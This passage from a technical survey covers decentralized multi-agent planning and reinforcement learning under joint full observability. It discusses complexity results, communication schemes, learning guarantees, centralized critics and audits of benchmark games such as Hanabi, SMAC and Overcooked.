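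Joint full observability makes a clear difference in this setting. With it, the shared information reveals the previous state, so each agent's policy is a table with an entry for each combination of previous state, previous joint action, newest observation and step. The table is polynomial in size and easy to check, so planning is in NP. It is also NP-hard, since a single step already contains the shared decision problem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. Without the assumption the problem includes every single-agent POMDP, so it is PSPACE-hard. It is also in PSPACE, because a computer can work through the shared histories one branch at a time and try every pair of rules at each step. Adding the results of Pynadath and Tambe gives the following classes, again for horizons shorter than the number of states:

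| Messages | With joint full observability | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Free and instant | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Free, one step late | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| At a price, or none at all | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |

### Sending a suggestion

People often say what they think the team should do without listing what they saw. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2024) propose a method in which agents do the same. It assumes that messages are free and perfect, that the agents start with the same belief, and that they know one another's policies.

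Each agent uses only its own observations to work out the joint action it would choose if it were in charge, and sends that action as a suggestion. One agent acts as coordinator and keeps a list of the beliefs each teammate might have. When a suggestion arrives, the coordinator deletes every belief under which that teammate would have suggested something else. It then picks a likely belief for each teammate, combines these with its own, and announces the joint action that the pooled plan gives for the combined belief.

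The coordinator combines beliefs by multiplying them state by state and rescaling the result, a method known as conflation. For the two rescuers, this gives the correct odds of 16 to 1. But it can count shared information twice. If both rescuers start out believing the left door is nine times as likely as the right one and neither hears anything, conflation makes it 81 times as likely. In one version of a meeting task on a 2 × 2 grid, combining the agents' exact beliefs this way earned 5.3, while the pooled controller earned 5.8.

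Asmar and Kochenderfer prove no bound on how much the method can lose. They ran each task 2,000 times, and for two agents the average discounted rewards include:

| Task | Known state | Pooled | Suggestions | One agent in charge, with only its own observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 200.0 | 59.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 |
| Box Pushing, noisier sensors | 240.1 | 204.3 | 199.8 | 178.8 |
| Mars Rover, random start | 24.9 | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
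| Meeting on 27 squares | 6.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

A suggestion reflects an agent's whole history, so it can carry information that the last observation lacks. But many beliefs lead to the same suggestion, so some of that information is lost, as the Mars Rover result shows. When agents sent a more precise label identifying the part of their plan that produced the suggestion, the team earned 23.9, matching the pooled controller.

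Because messages carry no penalty in these experiments, the agents could have achieved exactly the pooled value by broadcasting their observations. Suggestions don't shorten messages in Dec-Tiger, where an observation is one of two sounds and a suggestion is one of nine joint actions. Planning also takes no less computation than for a pooled controller, since the method needs the pooled plan plus one plan per agent. The better argument for suggestions is that people already use them, so they could work in teams that include humans.

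### Learning what to share

Agents that don't know the model have to learn when to communicate as well as how to act. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) look for conditions under which agents can learn both efficiently. Their agents share some information automatically and can share more if they accept a penalty. An information structure specifies who knows what and when. It is quasi-classical if, whenever one agent's action affects another, the second agent knows what the first knew when it acted.

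Liu and colleagues replace joint full observability with a weaker condition, γ-observability. Let b₁ and b₂ be any two probability distributions over states, and let Ob₁ and Ob₂ be the distributions over joint observations that they produce. The condition is that, for some γ greater than zero,

‖Ob₁ − Ob₂‖ ≥ γ ‖b₁ − b₂‖,

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute differences. In the example of two rescuers with signals that are correct with probability 0.8, the distributions over joint signals for a victim on the left and a victim on the right differ by 1.2, while the distributions over states differ by 2, so γ is 0.6. The largest possible γ is 1, and a team reaches it exactly when no joint observation can occur in two different states. That is joint full observability.

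When γ is positive, old evidence gradually stops mattering, so a planner can keep only the recent part of the common information. When γ is 1, the planner needs only the latest joint observation, as in Goldman and Zilberstein's result.

Liu and colleagues show that even with γ-observability, the problem can be intractable if any one of their other conditions is missing. Two of these conditions exclude much of what makes communication interesting in a Dec-MDP.

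One restriction is that an agent's decision whether to share may depend only on common information, although what it shares can be private. This rules out the best plan for the XOR game, in which agent 1 speaks only if its bit is 1. Agent 1 must instead always send its bit, which gives the team 1 − c, where c is the penalty for sending a message, or never send it, which gives 0.75. At c = 0.25, communication therefore doesn't help the restricted team, while the unrestricted team gets 0.875.

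The other condition is that if we leave out any one agent, the remaining agents' observations must still distinguish any two distributions over states. In a team of two, each agent's observations must do this alone. The two rescuers with noisy signals meet the condition, since each signal alone gives some information about the door. The two robots that see only their own positions don't, because robot 2's reading is the same wherever robot 1 is. So the guarantees cover agents with noisy views of the whole state, but not two agents who each see a different part of it perfectly.

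Under all the conditions, Liu and colleagues prove that agents can plan and learn a nearly optimal joint policy in quasi-polynomial time for several patterns of automatic sharing. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. They also assume that the planner can quickly solve the team's decision at each step, a problem that is NP-hard in general.

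Their experiments use Dec-Tiger and a meeting task on a 3 × 3 grid, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agents automatically share observations one step late and can pay to share them sooner. The table shows average values over 20 training runs, after subtracting the cost of messages:

| Task | Steps | No extra sharing | Price 0.1 | Price 0.05 | Price 0.01 | Everything shared for free |
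|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

In Dec-Tiger, the value rises as the penalty for sending messages falls, as expected. On the grid with ten steps, agents who received all the information without a penalty did much worse than those who were penalized for it, and worse than those who shared nothing extra. Extra information can't lower the best possible value, so the learning algorithm must have failed to find a good plan for the fully informed team.

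## Does the assumption make learning easier?

A planner is given the transition, reward and observation probabilities, but a learner must estimate them by trial and error and then find a good joint policy for the estimated model. Joint full observability makes the estimation much easier, provided the agents can pool their records during training. It helps little with finding the policy, because the estimated model is still a Dec-MDP, and finding the best policy for a Dec-MDP is NEXP-complete.

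Sample complexity is the number of episodes (complete runs of the task) a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy. A learner may need few episodes but still take impractically long to compute a policy from them.

### Learning the model by counting

Suppose a training program collects both agents' observations and actions after every episode. Under joint full observability, it can apply J to each pair of observations and recover the whole sequence of states. It then estimates each transition probability by counting:

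P̂(s, a₁, a₂, s′) = N(s, a₁, a₂, s′) / N(s, a₁, a₂),

where N is the number of times that combination has come up. If a robot's move succeeds with probability 0.8, then 400 attempts give an estimate with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02.

The program doesn't need to be given J. It can treat each pair of observations as a state, because the pair determines the true state. The probability of the next pair therefore depends only on the current pair and the actions. The table gets larger when several pairs correspond to one state.

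Small errors in the table cause only small errors in the value of a policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the absolute errors in each row of the table add up to at most ε. After t steps, the true and estimated probabilities of everything that could have happened differ by at most tε in total, which changes the expected reward at that step by at most tε/2. Over T steps, the value of a policy changes by at most

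ε/2 × (1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/4.

With ten steps and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.275 out of a possible 10. It holds for every joint policy, including those for separate agents, so the best policy in the estimated model is within 0.55 of the true optimum.

All of this depends on the agents pooling their records. Take a combination lock with a code of 20 binary digits. Agent 1 enters one digit per step, and the team earns 1 only if all 20 are right. At every step each agent sees a coin face, and the two faces match if all the digits so far are right and differ otherwise. The step number and the two faces determine the state, so the task has joint full observability. But agent 1's own face is a fair coin toss whatever it enters, so it learns nothing until the reward at the end, and on average it has to try half of the 2²⁰ (about a million) codes. If the agents compare their records after each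 episode, they can find the first wrong digit and correct it. Each failure therefore gives them at least one more digit of the code, so they open the lock after at most 20 failures.

Adding an idle observer to a Dec-POMDP doesn't make planning easier, but it can make learning much easier. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, note that learning a POMDP takes exponentially many samples in the worst case. Adding an observer that sees the state but doesn't share its records turns the task into a Dec-MDP, yet the acting agent still needs as many samples. If the observer shares its records after each episode, the learner can count transitions.

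Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, prove a similar contrast for two opponents. Their learner controls one player and sees only that player's observations. The two players' observations together reveal the state exactly, the opponent follows a fixed policy that the learner knows, and only the observation probabilities are unknown. Yet in some games with a length proportional to L, the learner's total shortfall from the value it could have guaranteed itself grows in proportion to the number of episodes for about the first 2ᴸ episodes. If the learner can watch a replay of each episode from both sides, the total shortfall after k episodes grows only in proportion to √k, so the average per episode tends to zero.

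### Observations that only hint at the state

Without joint full observability, the agents can't determine the state even by pooling their records. Suppose that in the lock task, comparing the two faces gives the right answer only 60% of the time. The agents can no longer find the first mistake from a single episode, but they can from many. They can enter the digits they already know, then a 0, and check whether the faces match at that step. The faces match in 60% of episodes if the 0 is right and in 40% if it is wrong. With 200 episodes for each digit, the agents choose correctly more than 99.7% of the time, so they find the whole code in 4,000 episodes with a probability of about 95%. If the comparison were right only half the time, they would again have to try half a million codes.

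Liu, Szepesvári and Jin turn this idea into a general condition. Let M be a matrix with one row for each joint observation and one column for each state, containing the probability of that observation in that state. The task is α-weakly revealing if the smallest singular value of M is at least α at every step. For any two probability distributions b and b′ over states, this implies

‖Mb − Mb′‖₂ ≥ α ‖b − b′‖₂,

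where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. This resembles γ-observability, which measures the same differences by adding up their absolute values. If the agents in the noisy lock task record only whether the faces match, α is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

The condition is about distributions over states because being able to tell any two individual states apart isn't enough. Suppose there are four possible signals. State A produces signal 1 or 2 with equal probability, B produces 3 or 4, C produces 1 or 3, and D produces 2 or 4. Any two of these states have different signal distributions. But an even mixture of A and B makes all four signals equally likely, and so does an even mixture of C and D, so no amount of data on the signals at that step can distinguish the two mixtures.

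Joint full observability satisfies the condition for some positive α, because no two states share a joint observation. α is 1 only if each state has a single joint observation that it always produces. In the example where the two rescuers see coin faces, each state produces two equally likely pairs, so α is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

For tasks that satisfy the condition, Liu, Szepesvári and Jin use an algorithm that works as follows:

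1. Keep every model that explains the data so far almost as well as the best-fitting model.
2. For each joint policy, calculate its value under the most favourable of these models.
3. Play an equilibrium of the game with these optimistic values. For a team, this can be the joint policy with the highest optimistic value.
4. Add the new episode to the data and repeat.

The policy is nearly optimal if it does as well as predicted, and otherwise the results are evidence against the model used to make the prediction. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in the numbers of states, joint actions and joint observations, the horizon, 1/α and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Only the agents' joint observations have to be informative, so one agent's sensors can be useless as long as the others make up for them. However, the number of joint observations grows exponentially with the number of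 agents, so ten agents with three possible observations each have 59,049.

The algorithm also handles tasks with more states than joint observations, as long as the observations over m consecutive steps are informative enough. The number of episodes it needs then grows exponentially with m.

None of this makes the computation feasible, because step 2 goes through every deterministic joint policy, and even short tasks have far too many to list.

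### Learning in quasi-polynomial time

In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, Liu and Zhang (2023) look for conditions that keep both the number of samples and the computing time manageable. They combine γ-observability of the joint observations with information sharing while the agents act, and prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard with only one of the two.

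Two extreme cases show why. If the agents share everything but their observations carry little information about the state, the team is effectively a single controller facing a general POMDP. If the joint observations reveal the state but the agents share nothing, the problem can be just as hard. We can take any POMDP and add an idle agent that sees the state. This makes γ equal to 1, but the acting agent still has to solve the original POMDP.

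With both conditions, Liu and Zhang give an algorithm that learns an approximate equilibrium with a number of samples and a computing time of

(AO)^(Cγ⁻⁴ log(SHO/(γε))) × log(1/δ),

where S, A and O are the numbers of states, joint actions and joint observations, H is the horizon, ε is the permitted error, δ is the probability of failure and C is a constant. The exponent grows only logarithmically, so this is quasi-polynomial. The result covers several patterns of sharing, including teams that share everything at once and teams that share everything one step late.

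An equilibrium is a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part, and it may be far from the best joint policy. In the Climb Game, the safer pair of actions worth 7 is an equilibrium, although another pair is worth 11.

To find the team's best policy, the algorithm has to choose the best combination of the agents' rules at each step, which is NP-hard in general. Liu and Zhang identify three situations in which it is easy:

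- Only one agent affects the next state at each step, and the reward is a sum of one term per agent.
- The agents' private information is nested, so that each agent knows everything that the agents below it know.
- Every agent has its own part of the state, its own observations and its own reward, and doesn't affect the others.

Most of the sharing patterns satisfy one of the first two conditions. Teams that share everything one step late need the third condition, which leaves the agents almost nothing to coordinate.

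### The lower bound after October 2026

These algorithms build on a planner for a single decision-maker. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, proved that in a γ-observable POMDP, a controller can base its decisions on a short window of recent actions and observations and still do nearly as well as possible. Old evidence fades fast enough that a window of about log(SH/ε)/γ⁴ steps is sufficient. Their planner takes time

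H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴).

They also proved that no planner can be much faster if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true. ETH is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c greater than zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations.

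In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

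Neither the planner of Golowich and colleagues nor the learning algorithms of Liu and Zhang rely on ETH. The classifications of MDPs, POMDPs, Dec-MDPs and Dec-POMDPs as P-, PSPACE- and NEXP-complete don't either. Only the claim that quasi-polynomial time is close to the best possible has to change, and only slightly.

The lower bound comes from turning a 3-SAT formula into a γ-observable POMDP. In each of many trials, a clause is drawn at random, and the controller assigns values to all n variables, one block at a time. It passes if these values satisfy the clause. At each step its sensor shows the whole state, including the clause, with probability γ, and a random state otherwise. If some assignment satisfies the formula, a controller that always uses it passes every trial. If none does, the controller can be sure of passing only when it learns the clause in time. In some trials the sensor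 shows only random states, and the controller then fails with probability at least 1/m, where m is the number of clauses. With enough trials, its chance of passing them all is at most one half.

For a fixed γ, the resulting POMDP has size K of about 2^O(√n), so a polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(√n), far faster than the new algorithm does. For n = 65,536, the exponent √n is 256, while the new algorithm's exponent, n log log n/√(log n), is 65,536, with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored. So if 3-SAT has no 2^O(√n)-time algorithm, observable POMDPs still have no polynomial-time planner. Even a planner that took time K^((log K)^0.9) would solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(n^0.95), which is also faster than the new algorithm for large n. The refutation therefore allows only planners slightly faster than that of Golowich and colleagues, and it doesn't provide one, because an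 algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't solve POMDPs.

Golowich and colleagues also used ETH to show that planning can take exponential time when the sensors can tell any two states apart but not all mixtures of states, as in the example with four signals. Their construction for this case has polynomial size, so planning to within an error of 1/m is still NP-hard.

A newer condition, decodability, makes planning easier for a wider class of problems. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) call a POMDP ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation is right with probability at least ρ in every state. For a pooled controller, joint full observability is the case ρ = 1, with J as the guessing rule. For the two rescuers with noisy signals, ρ is 0.8, the probability that a pooled controller picks the right door.

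Dobson and colleagues give a planner that takes quasi-polynomial time for any fixed ρ. All observable POMDPs are decodable, but some decodable POMDPs aren't observable. For example, if the robots know their positions but can't sense whether one stretch of ground is sandy, γ is zero because two states produce the same observations. But a random guess about the sand is right half the time, so ρ is 1/2. With ten such stretches, ρ falls to 1/1,024, and the guarantee becomes useless in practice because the exponent in the running time is proportional to 1/ρ. Finding the best ρ takes polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard. The paper also adopts the lower bound based on ETH, so that bound now needs the weaker assumption about 3-SAT too.

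Decodability helps a controller that already knows the model, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner can find it. Suppose the agents in the lock task see only the step number. Each observation then has two possible states, depending on whether the digits so far are right, so ρ is 1/2. Planning is trivial for anyone who knows the code, but a learner still has to try half a million codes on average.

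### Training together and acting apart

Most practical methods don't estimate a model. They adjust the agents' policies directly and use pooled information only during training, an approach known as centralised training with decentralised execution. In one common version, each agent has an actor, a neural network that maps its local history to action probabilities. A separate network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. Training repeats these steps:

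1. The agents play an episode, and each chooses its actions from its own local history.
2. The training program records everyone's observations, actions and rewards, and the state.
3. The program adjusts the critic so that its estimate for each step comes closer to the reward at that step plus its estimate for the next one.
4. It adjusts each actor to make actions with high estimates more likely.

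After training, the program discards the critic, and each agent needs only its actor and its own observations. Under joint full observability, the program can work out the state from the pooled observations. Without this assumption, the state has to come from a simulator or extra sensors available only during training.

Another version uses a mixing network. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions from its own history, and the mixing network combines these estimates into a value for the whole team, with weights that can depend on the state. In QMIX, a widely used example, raising one agent's estimate can never lower the team's value, so if each agent chooses its own highest-rated action, the combination also has the highest team value. This restriction prevents QMIX from representing some tasks exactly. One is the game where the XOR of the agents' choices must equal the AND of their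 bits. When both bits are 1, changing agent 1's choice from 0 to 1 helps if agent 2 chooses 0 and hurts if agent 2 chooses 1, so no single rating of agent 1's two choices is right in both cases.

### Why the state is not enough for a critic

Under joint full observability, a critic that receives the state has all the information about the world that the agents have together. This is enough for a pooled controller. It may not be enough for separate agents, because each will choose its later actions from its own information, and the state doesn't show what that information is.

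Suppose a victim is behind the left or the right door, with equal probability. Rescuer 2 can see which door it is but can't act or send messages. Rescuer 1 first decides whether to look, which subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and then opens a door. The team earns 1 if the victim is behind it. Rescuer 2's observations reveal the state at every step, so the task has joint full observability. The best plan is for rescuer 1 to look and then open the correct door, which has a value of 0.9. Guessing without looking has a value of 0.5.

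Now suppose that early in training, rescuer 1 looks half the time and always opens the right door after looking. When the victim is on the left, it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average, and the same is true on the right. A critic that receives only the state learns the value 0.75 for the second step, whether rescuer 1 has looked or not:

| First action | Estimate from a critic with the state only | True value |
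|---|---|---|
| Look | −0.1 + 0.75 = 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Don't look | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Training therefore makes looking less likely. As rescuer 1 looks less often, the critic's value for the second step falls, but looking always appears to be worth 0.1 less than not looking. Rescuer 1 ends up never looking, and the team gets 0.5 instead of 0.9.

In general, the value of continuing from some step depends on the state and on both local histories. A critic that receives only the state learns the average

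V(s) = Σ over h₁, h₂ of P(h₁, h₂ | s) × V(s, h₁, h₂),

which hides the differences between histories that occur in the same state. In this small example, a critic trained on the total reward of whole episodes would rate looking correctly, but its training data would be noisier. In longer tasks it would still average over everything the agents saw before the step it evaluates.

Giving the critic the current joint observation as well would solve the problem here, because it would show whether rescuer 1 had looked. If rescuer 1 had to wait a step before opening the door, the current observation would no longer show this, and the critic would need the histories. The state alone is enough if it determines how likely each agent is to take each action. It does in Recycling Robots when each robot chooses its actions from its own battery level and the current step.

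Lyu and colleagues analysed the bias of state-based critics in 2022. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also argues that these critics can push history-based policies in the wrong direction, although researchers often assume they can only help. Training with a history-based critic converges to a local optimum, which is an equilibrium, but this is not guaranteed with a state-based critic.

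The same paper proves that a critic that receives all the agents' histories changes the policies in the same way, on average, as separate critics that each receive one agent's history, but the two approaches differ in how noisy the changes are. In the XOR game, suppose agent 2 always chooses 0, and agent 1 has the bit 1 and chooses 0. The team then scores 1 if agent 2's bit is 0, and 0 otherwise. A critic with both histories rates agent 1's choice as 1 in half the episodes and 0 in the other half, while a critic with only agent 1's history rates it as 0.5 every time. So a central critic isn't automatically better for training the actors, even if it has all the relevant information.

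### Learning from the state with guarantees

Expert distillation is another popular way to use the state in training. A programmer trains an expert that sees the state, then trains the agents to imitate it from their own observations. This also fails in the rescue example. The expert knows where the victim is, so it goes straight to the right door without looking and earns 1. An agent that imitates it doesn't look either, so it has to guess which door is right.

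*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that distillation, in which an agent learns to copy an expert that sees the state, can fail even in observable POMDPs. The paper proves that distillation works, with polynomially many samples and in polynomial time, under its "deterministic filter condition". Roughly, this means that an agent that knows the previous state can always work out the next one from its action and observation, so it can keep track of the state and copy the expert. Joint full observability gives this ability to a controller that pools the agents' observations, but not to each agent separately.

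For observable POMDPs in general, Cai and colleagues modify the critic instead. During training, they use the true states to learn a belief, the probability of each state given the recent history. They then weight the critic's values by this belief, so the actor's updates reflect what the agent could know when it acted.

Their results, together with the earlier ones, show what access to the state in training does for a single controller:

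| The controller's observations | Without the state in training | With the state in training |
|---|---|---|
| Determine the state | Polynomial samples and time | The same |
| γ-observable | Quasi-polynomial samples and time | Polynomial samples, quasi-polynomial time |
| Any | Exponentially many samples in the worst case | Polynomial samples, but planning is still PSPACE-hard |

The bottom row includes learners that see the state only after each episode ends. Cai and colleagues point out that this can make planning difficult even if the true POMDP is observable. The learner has to plan with an estimated model, and if it has seen too little of some states, the estimated observations for those states may not be informative enough for a fast planner.

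Cai and colleagues extend both approaches to several agents who share some information while they act. Their algorithms use polynomially many samples and run in polynomial time under the deterministic filter condition. In observable tasks, the algorithms still use polynomially many samples but run in quasi-polynomial time. The agents need to share information even though the training program has access to everything, because after training each agent can act only on the information it receives.

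## Do the standard test environments require agents to handle private views?

Researchers mostly compare learning methods by their scores in a handful of simulated games, which they usually model as Dec-POMDPs. A game can hide part of the state without hurting the agents' performance, so a high score is evidence that a method can cope with private views only if agents that make no attempt to handle them score worse.

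### What the agents can see

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each dish they deliver. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) describes the game as fully observable. Each cook sees the whole kitchen, so joint full observability holds trivially. The JaxMARL software library includes versions of most of the games below.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. Each player sees everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards, and the team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25. Everyone can see the played cards, the discards, and the remaining hint tokens and lives.

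With two players, each sees the other's hand, so their observations together contain both hands and everything public. They also determine which cards are left in the deck, because those are the only cards that nobody can see. The order of the deck is all that is missing, and the modeller can treat it in two ways:

- **The state leaves out the order, and each draw is a matter of chance.** If ten cards are left and two of them are red 1s, the next card is a red 1 with probability 0.2. The state determines these odds, so the Markov property holds. A mapping J from joint observations to states exists, and Hanabi is a Dec-MDP.
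- **The state includes the order.** Chance shuffles the deck once, and every later draw is predetermined. Two states that differ only in the order of the remaining cards produce the same joint observation, so J cannot exist.

Every joint policy has the same value in both models, because a card from a shuffled deck is as random as a card drawn by chance. The pooled value and the loss from separation are also the same. Only the known-state value can differ, since a controller that sees the state in the second model knows which cards are coming. The loss from sensing is therefore zero in the first model and may be positive in the second. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call the game a Dec-MDP and describe a single player who knows all the cards, including the deck order, as "cheating".

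Both losses are small for a well-prepared team of five. The best hand-written program that Bard and colleagues tested averages 24.89 points out of 25, so the losses total at most about 0.11 points. The program relies on a convention that encodes information about several players' cards in one hint.

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one army unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent. A unit sees only what is within its sight range. If an enemy is beyond every unit's range, the team's combined observations do not include its position, so SMAC lacks joint full observability.

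| Environment | What each agent sees | Joint full observability |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | The whole kitchen | Yes, each agent sees the state |
| Speaker–Listener | One agent sees which landmark is the goal, the other sees where the landmarks are | Yes |
| Hanabi, draws as chance | All hands but its own | Yes |
| Hanabi, deck order in the state | All hands but its own | No |
| SMAC | Whatever is within its sight range | No, when an enemy is out of everyone's range |
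| OvercookedV2 | Nearby squares, including the recipe if it is close enough | No, when neither cook is near the recipe |

Speaker–Listener comes from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), a set of simple two-dimensional tasks. The speaker can't move but sends short messages to a listener that can move.

### Redesigning the games

If a game always starts the same way and nothing in it is random, agents can memorise a list of moves and ignore their observations. Both the loss from sensing and the loss from separation are then zero, however little the agents see. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether SMAC is close to this case by training policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity. These blind policies did as well as normal ones on several maps and won a fair share of battles on others. Training failed to produce a good blind policy on only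 four maps.

Ellis and colleagues also found that units in SMAC see so far that all of them can see most of the useful information. They call partial observability "meaningful" only if one agent sees something that matters to another agent's choices and that the other can't see or infer. This is close to the condition for a loss from separation. Their definition excludes information that no agent can discover, because it can't help the team choose.

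SMACv2 randomises the units in each team and their starting positions, and gives each type of unit its true sight and attack range. Blind policies fail on all its maps. In an optional extension, the first unit to spot an enemy sees it normally, but each of its teammates can see that enemy only with probability p. Teammates that can't see it remain unable to for the rest of the battle, even at close range. With six units against five, the learning methods QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some maps at p = 1 and struggled at p = 0. At p = 0.5 they did about as badly as at p = 0.

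Lowering p mostly changes which units see an enemy, not whether any unit does, so the extension mainly raises the loss from separation. It can also raise the loss from sensing, because at p = 0 an enemy becomes invisible to the whole team if the unit that spotted it dies or moves away.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, had a different complaint about Overcooked. Researchers use it to test whether agents can work with partners they have never met, and agents that do well with their training partner often fail with a stranger. Gessler and colleagues suspected that the agents failed only because strangers led them into unfamiliar situations. They trained ten pairs of agents separately, collected situations from games between agents of different pairs, and used these as starting points for further training, in which agents still never played with a stranger.

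OvercookedV2 gives cooks private information. Each cook sees only a limited area, and the recipe is drawn at random and shown on an indicator that a cook can read only from nearby. In the new layouts, one cook typically knows the recipe while the other does much of the cooking. Some layouts have a button that reveals the recipe for a small penalty. A correct delivery earns 20 points, and a wrong one can lose 20.

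| Layout | Usual training: own partner / stranger | Extra starting points: own partner / stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Overcooked, Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |
| OvercookedV2, Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 |
| OvercookedV2, Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 |
| OvercookedV2, Test Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 |

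The extra starting points remove most of the gap in the original kitchens. They help much less in the last two rows, where scores with strangers stay below zero. Demo Cook Simple is in between, so unfamiliar situations seem to explain a good part of the failure there. These results are good evidence that the new layouts test something the old ones don't, but they concern play with strangers. Agents that train together score well even in the new layouts, because they settle on private signals, such as leaving an ingredient on a particular counter.

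### An audit of 37 scenarios

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained agents in these games use memory and private information. They trained agents with and without memory using two standard actor-critic methods, IPPO, which gives each agent its own critic, and MAPPO, which uses a centralised one. They ran each combination ten times in 37 scenarios, but left out MAPPO in the original Overcooked, where a centralised critic adds nothing. The StarCraft scenarios came from SMAX, which imitates SMAC and SMACv2 without the StarCraft software. The MaBrax scenarios divide the joints of a simulated robot among several agents.

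Memory counts as useful in a scenario if agents with memory score significantly higher and their actions depend on what they remember. To measure this dependence, Tessera and colleagues use history–action relevance (HAR):

HAR = H(A | O) − H(A | O, M),

where A is the agent's action, O its current observation and M its memory. H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. HAR is thus the amount by which knowing the agent's memory reduces our uncertainty about its action, once we know what it currently sees. Dividing by H(A | O) gives a score between 0 and 1.

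Suppose an agent reaches a fork that always looks the same, and turns left or right equally often. Its observation leaves one bit of uncertainty about which way it will turn. If it always turns towards the side where it saw a light earlier, its memory removes all of that uncertainty and HAR is 1. If it follows the light 90% of the time, 0.47 bits remain and HAR is 0.53. If it tosses a coin, HAR is 0. An agent that always follows the light has an HAR of 1 even if both paths lead to the same place, so the audit also compares scores.

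Three other measures concern pairs of agents:

- **Private information flow** is how much one agent's history and current observation help predict the other's action, beyond what the other's own history and observation already reveal.
- **Synchronous coordination** is how closely the agents' simultaneous actions are related, beyond what their current observations explain.
- **Temporal coordination** is how much one agent's past helps predict the other's next action, beyond the other's own past.

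A scenario counts as showing one of these if any agent, under any of the training methods, scores above a baseline. Tessera and colleagues got the baseline by shuffling each agent's actions within an episode and measuring again.

| Games | Memory helps | Private information flow | Synchronous coordination | Temporal coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
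| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 16 of 37 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

HAR exceeded its baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory improved scores in only 16 (43%). Private information flow appeared in one of the five original Overcooked layouts (20%) and nine of the 11 in OvercookedV2 (82%). Tessera and colleagues take the increase as a sign that their measure works, since Gessler and colleagues deliberately added private information to OvercookedV2. SMACv2's redesign did not raise the share, which was 67% for both sets of SMAX maps, although the newer set has only three maps and the audit did not include the extension with p.

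MPE was the only group in which every scenario passed every test. In Speaker–Listener, one of its three tasks, memory raised the score by 14.8 points, the most in the group. So agents can benefit from using memory and each other's information even in a game with joint full observability.

### What the audit can and can't establish

Tessera and colleagues warn that their measures describe the policies these algorithms learned, and that stronger or weaker algorithms might give different results. In OvercookedV2, for example, a cook that reads the recipe and walks away can no longer see it, so memory should help, but it never helped significantly. In Demo Cook Simple, the median difference was 61 points in favour of agents without memory. Memory can't lower the best possible score, so the training must have failed to find a good policy, and the zero in the table doesn't show that memory is unnecessary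 in these layouts.

The result for Hanabi has a similar weakness. Tessera and colleagues attribute the result to IPPO and MAPPO failing to make good use of memory in this game. The software may also leave agents little to remember. In the version Bard and colleagues released, a player's observation includes a record of past hints by default, which they say removes the memory task.

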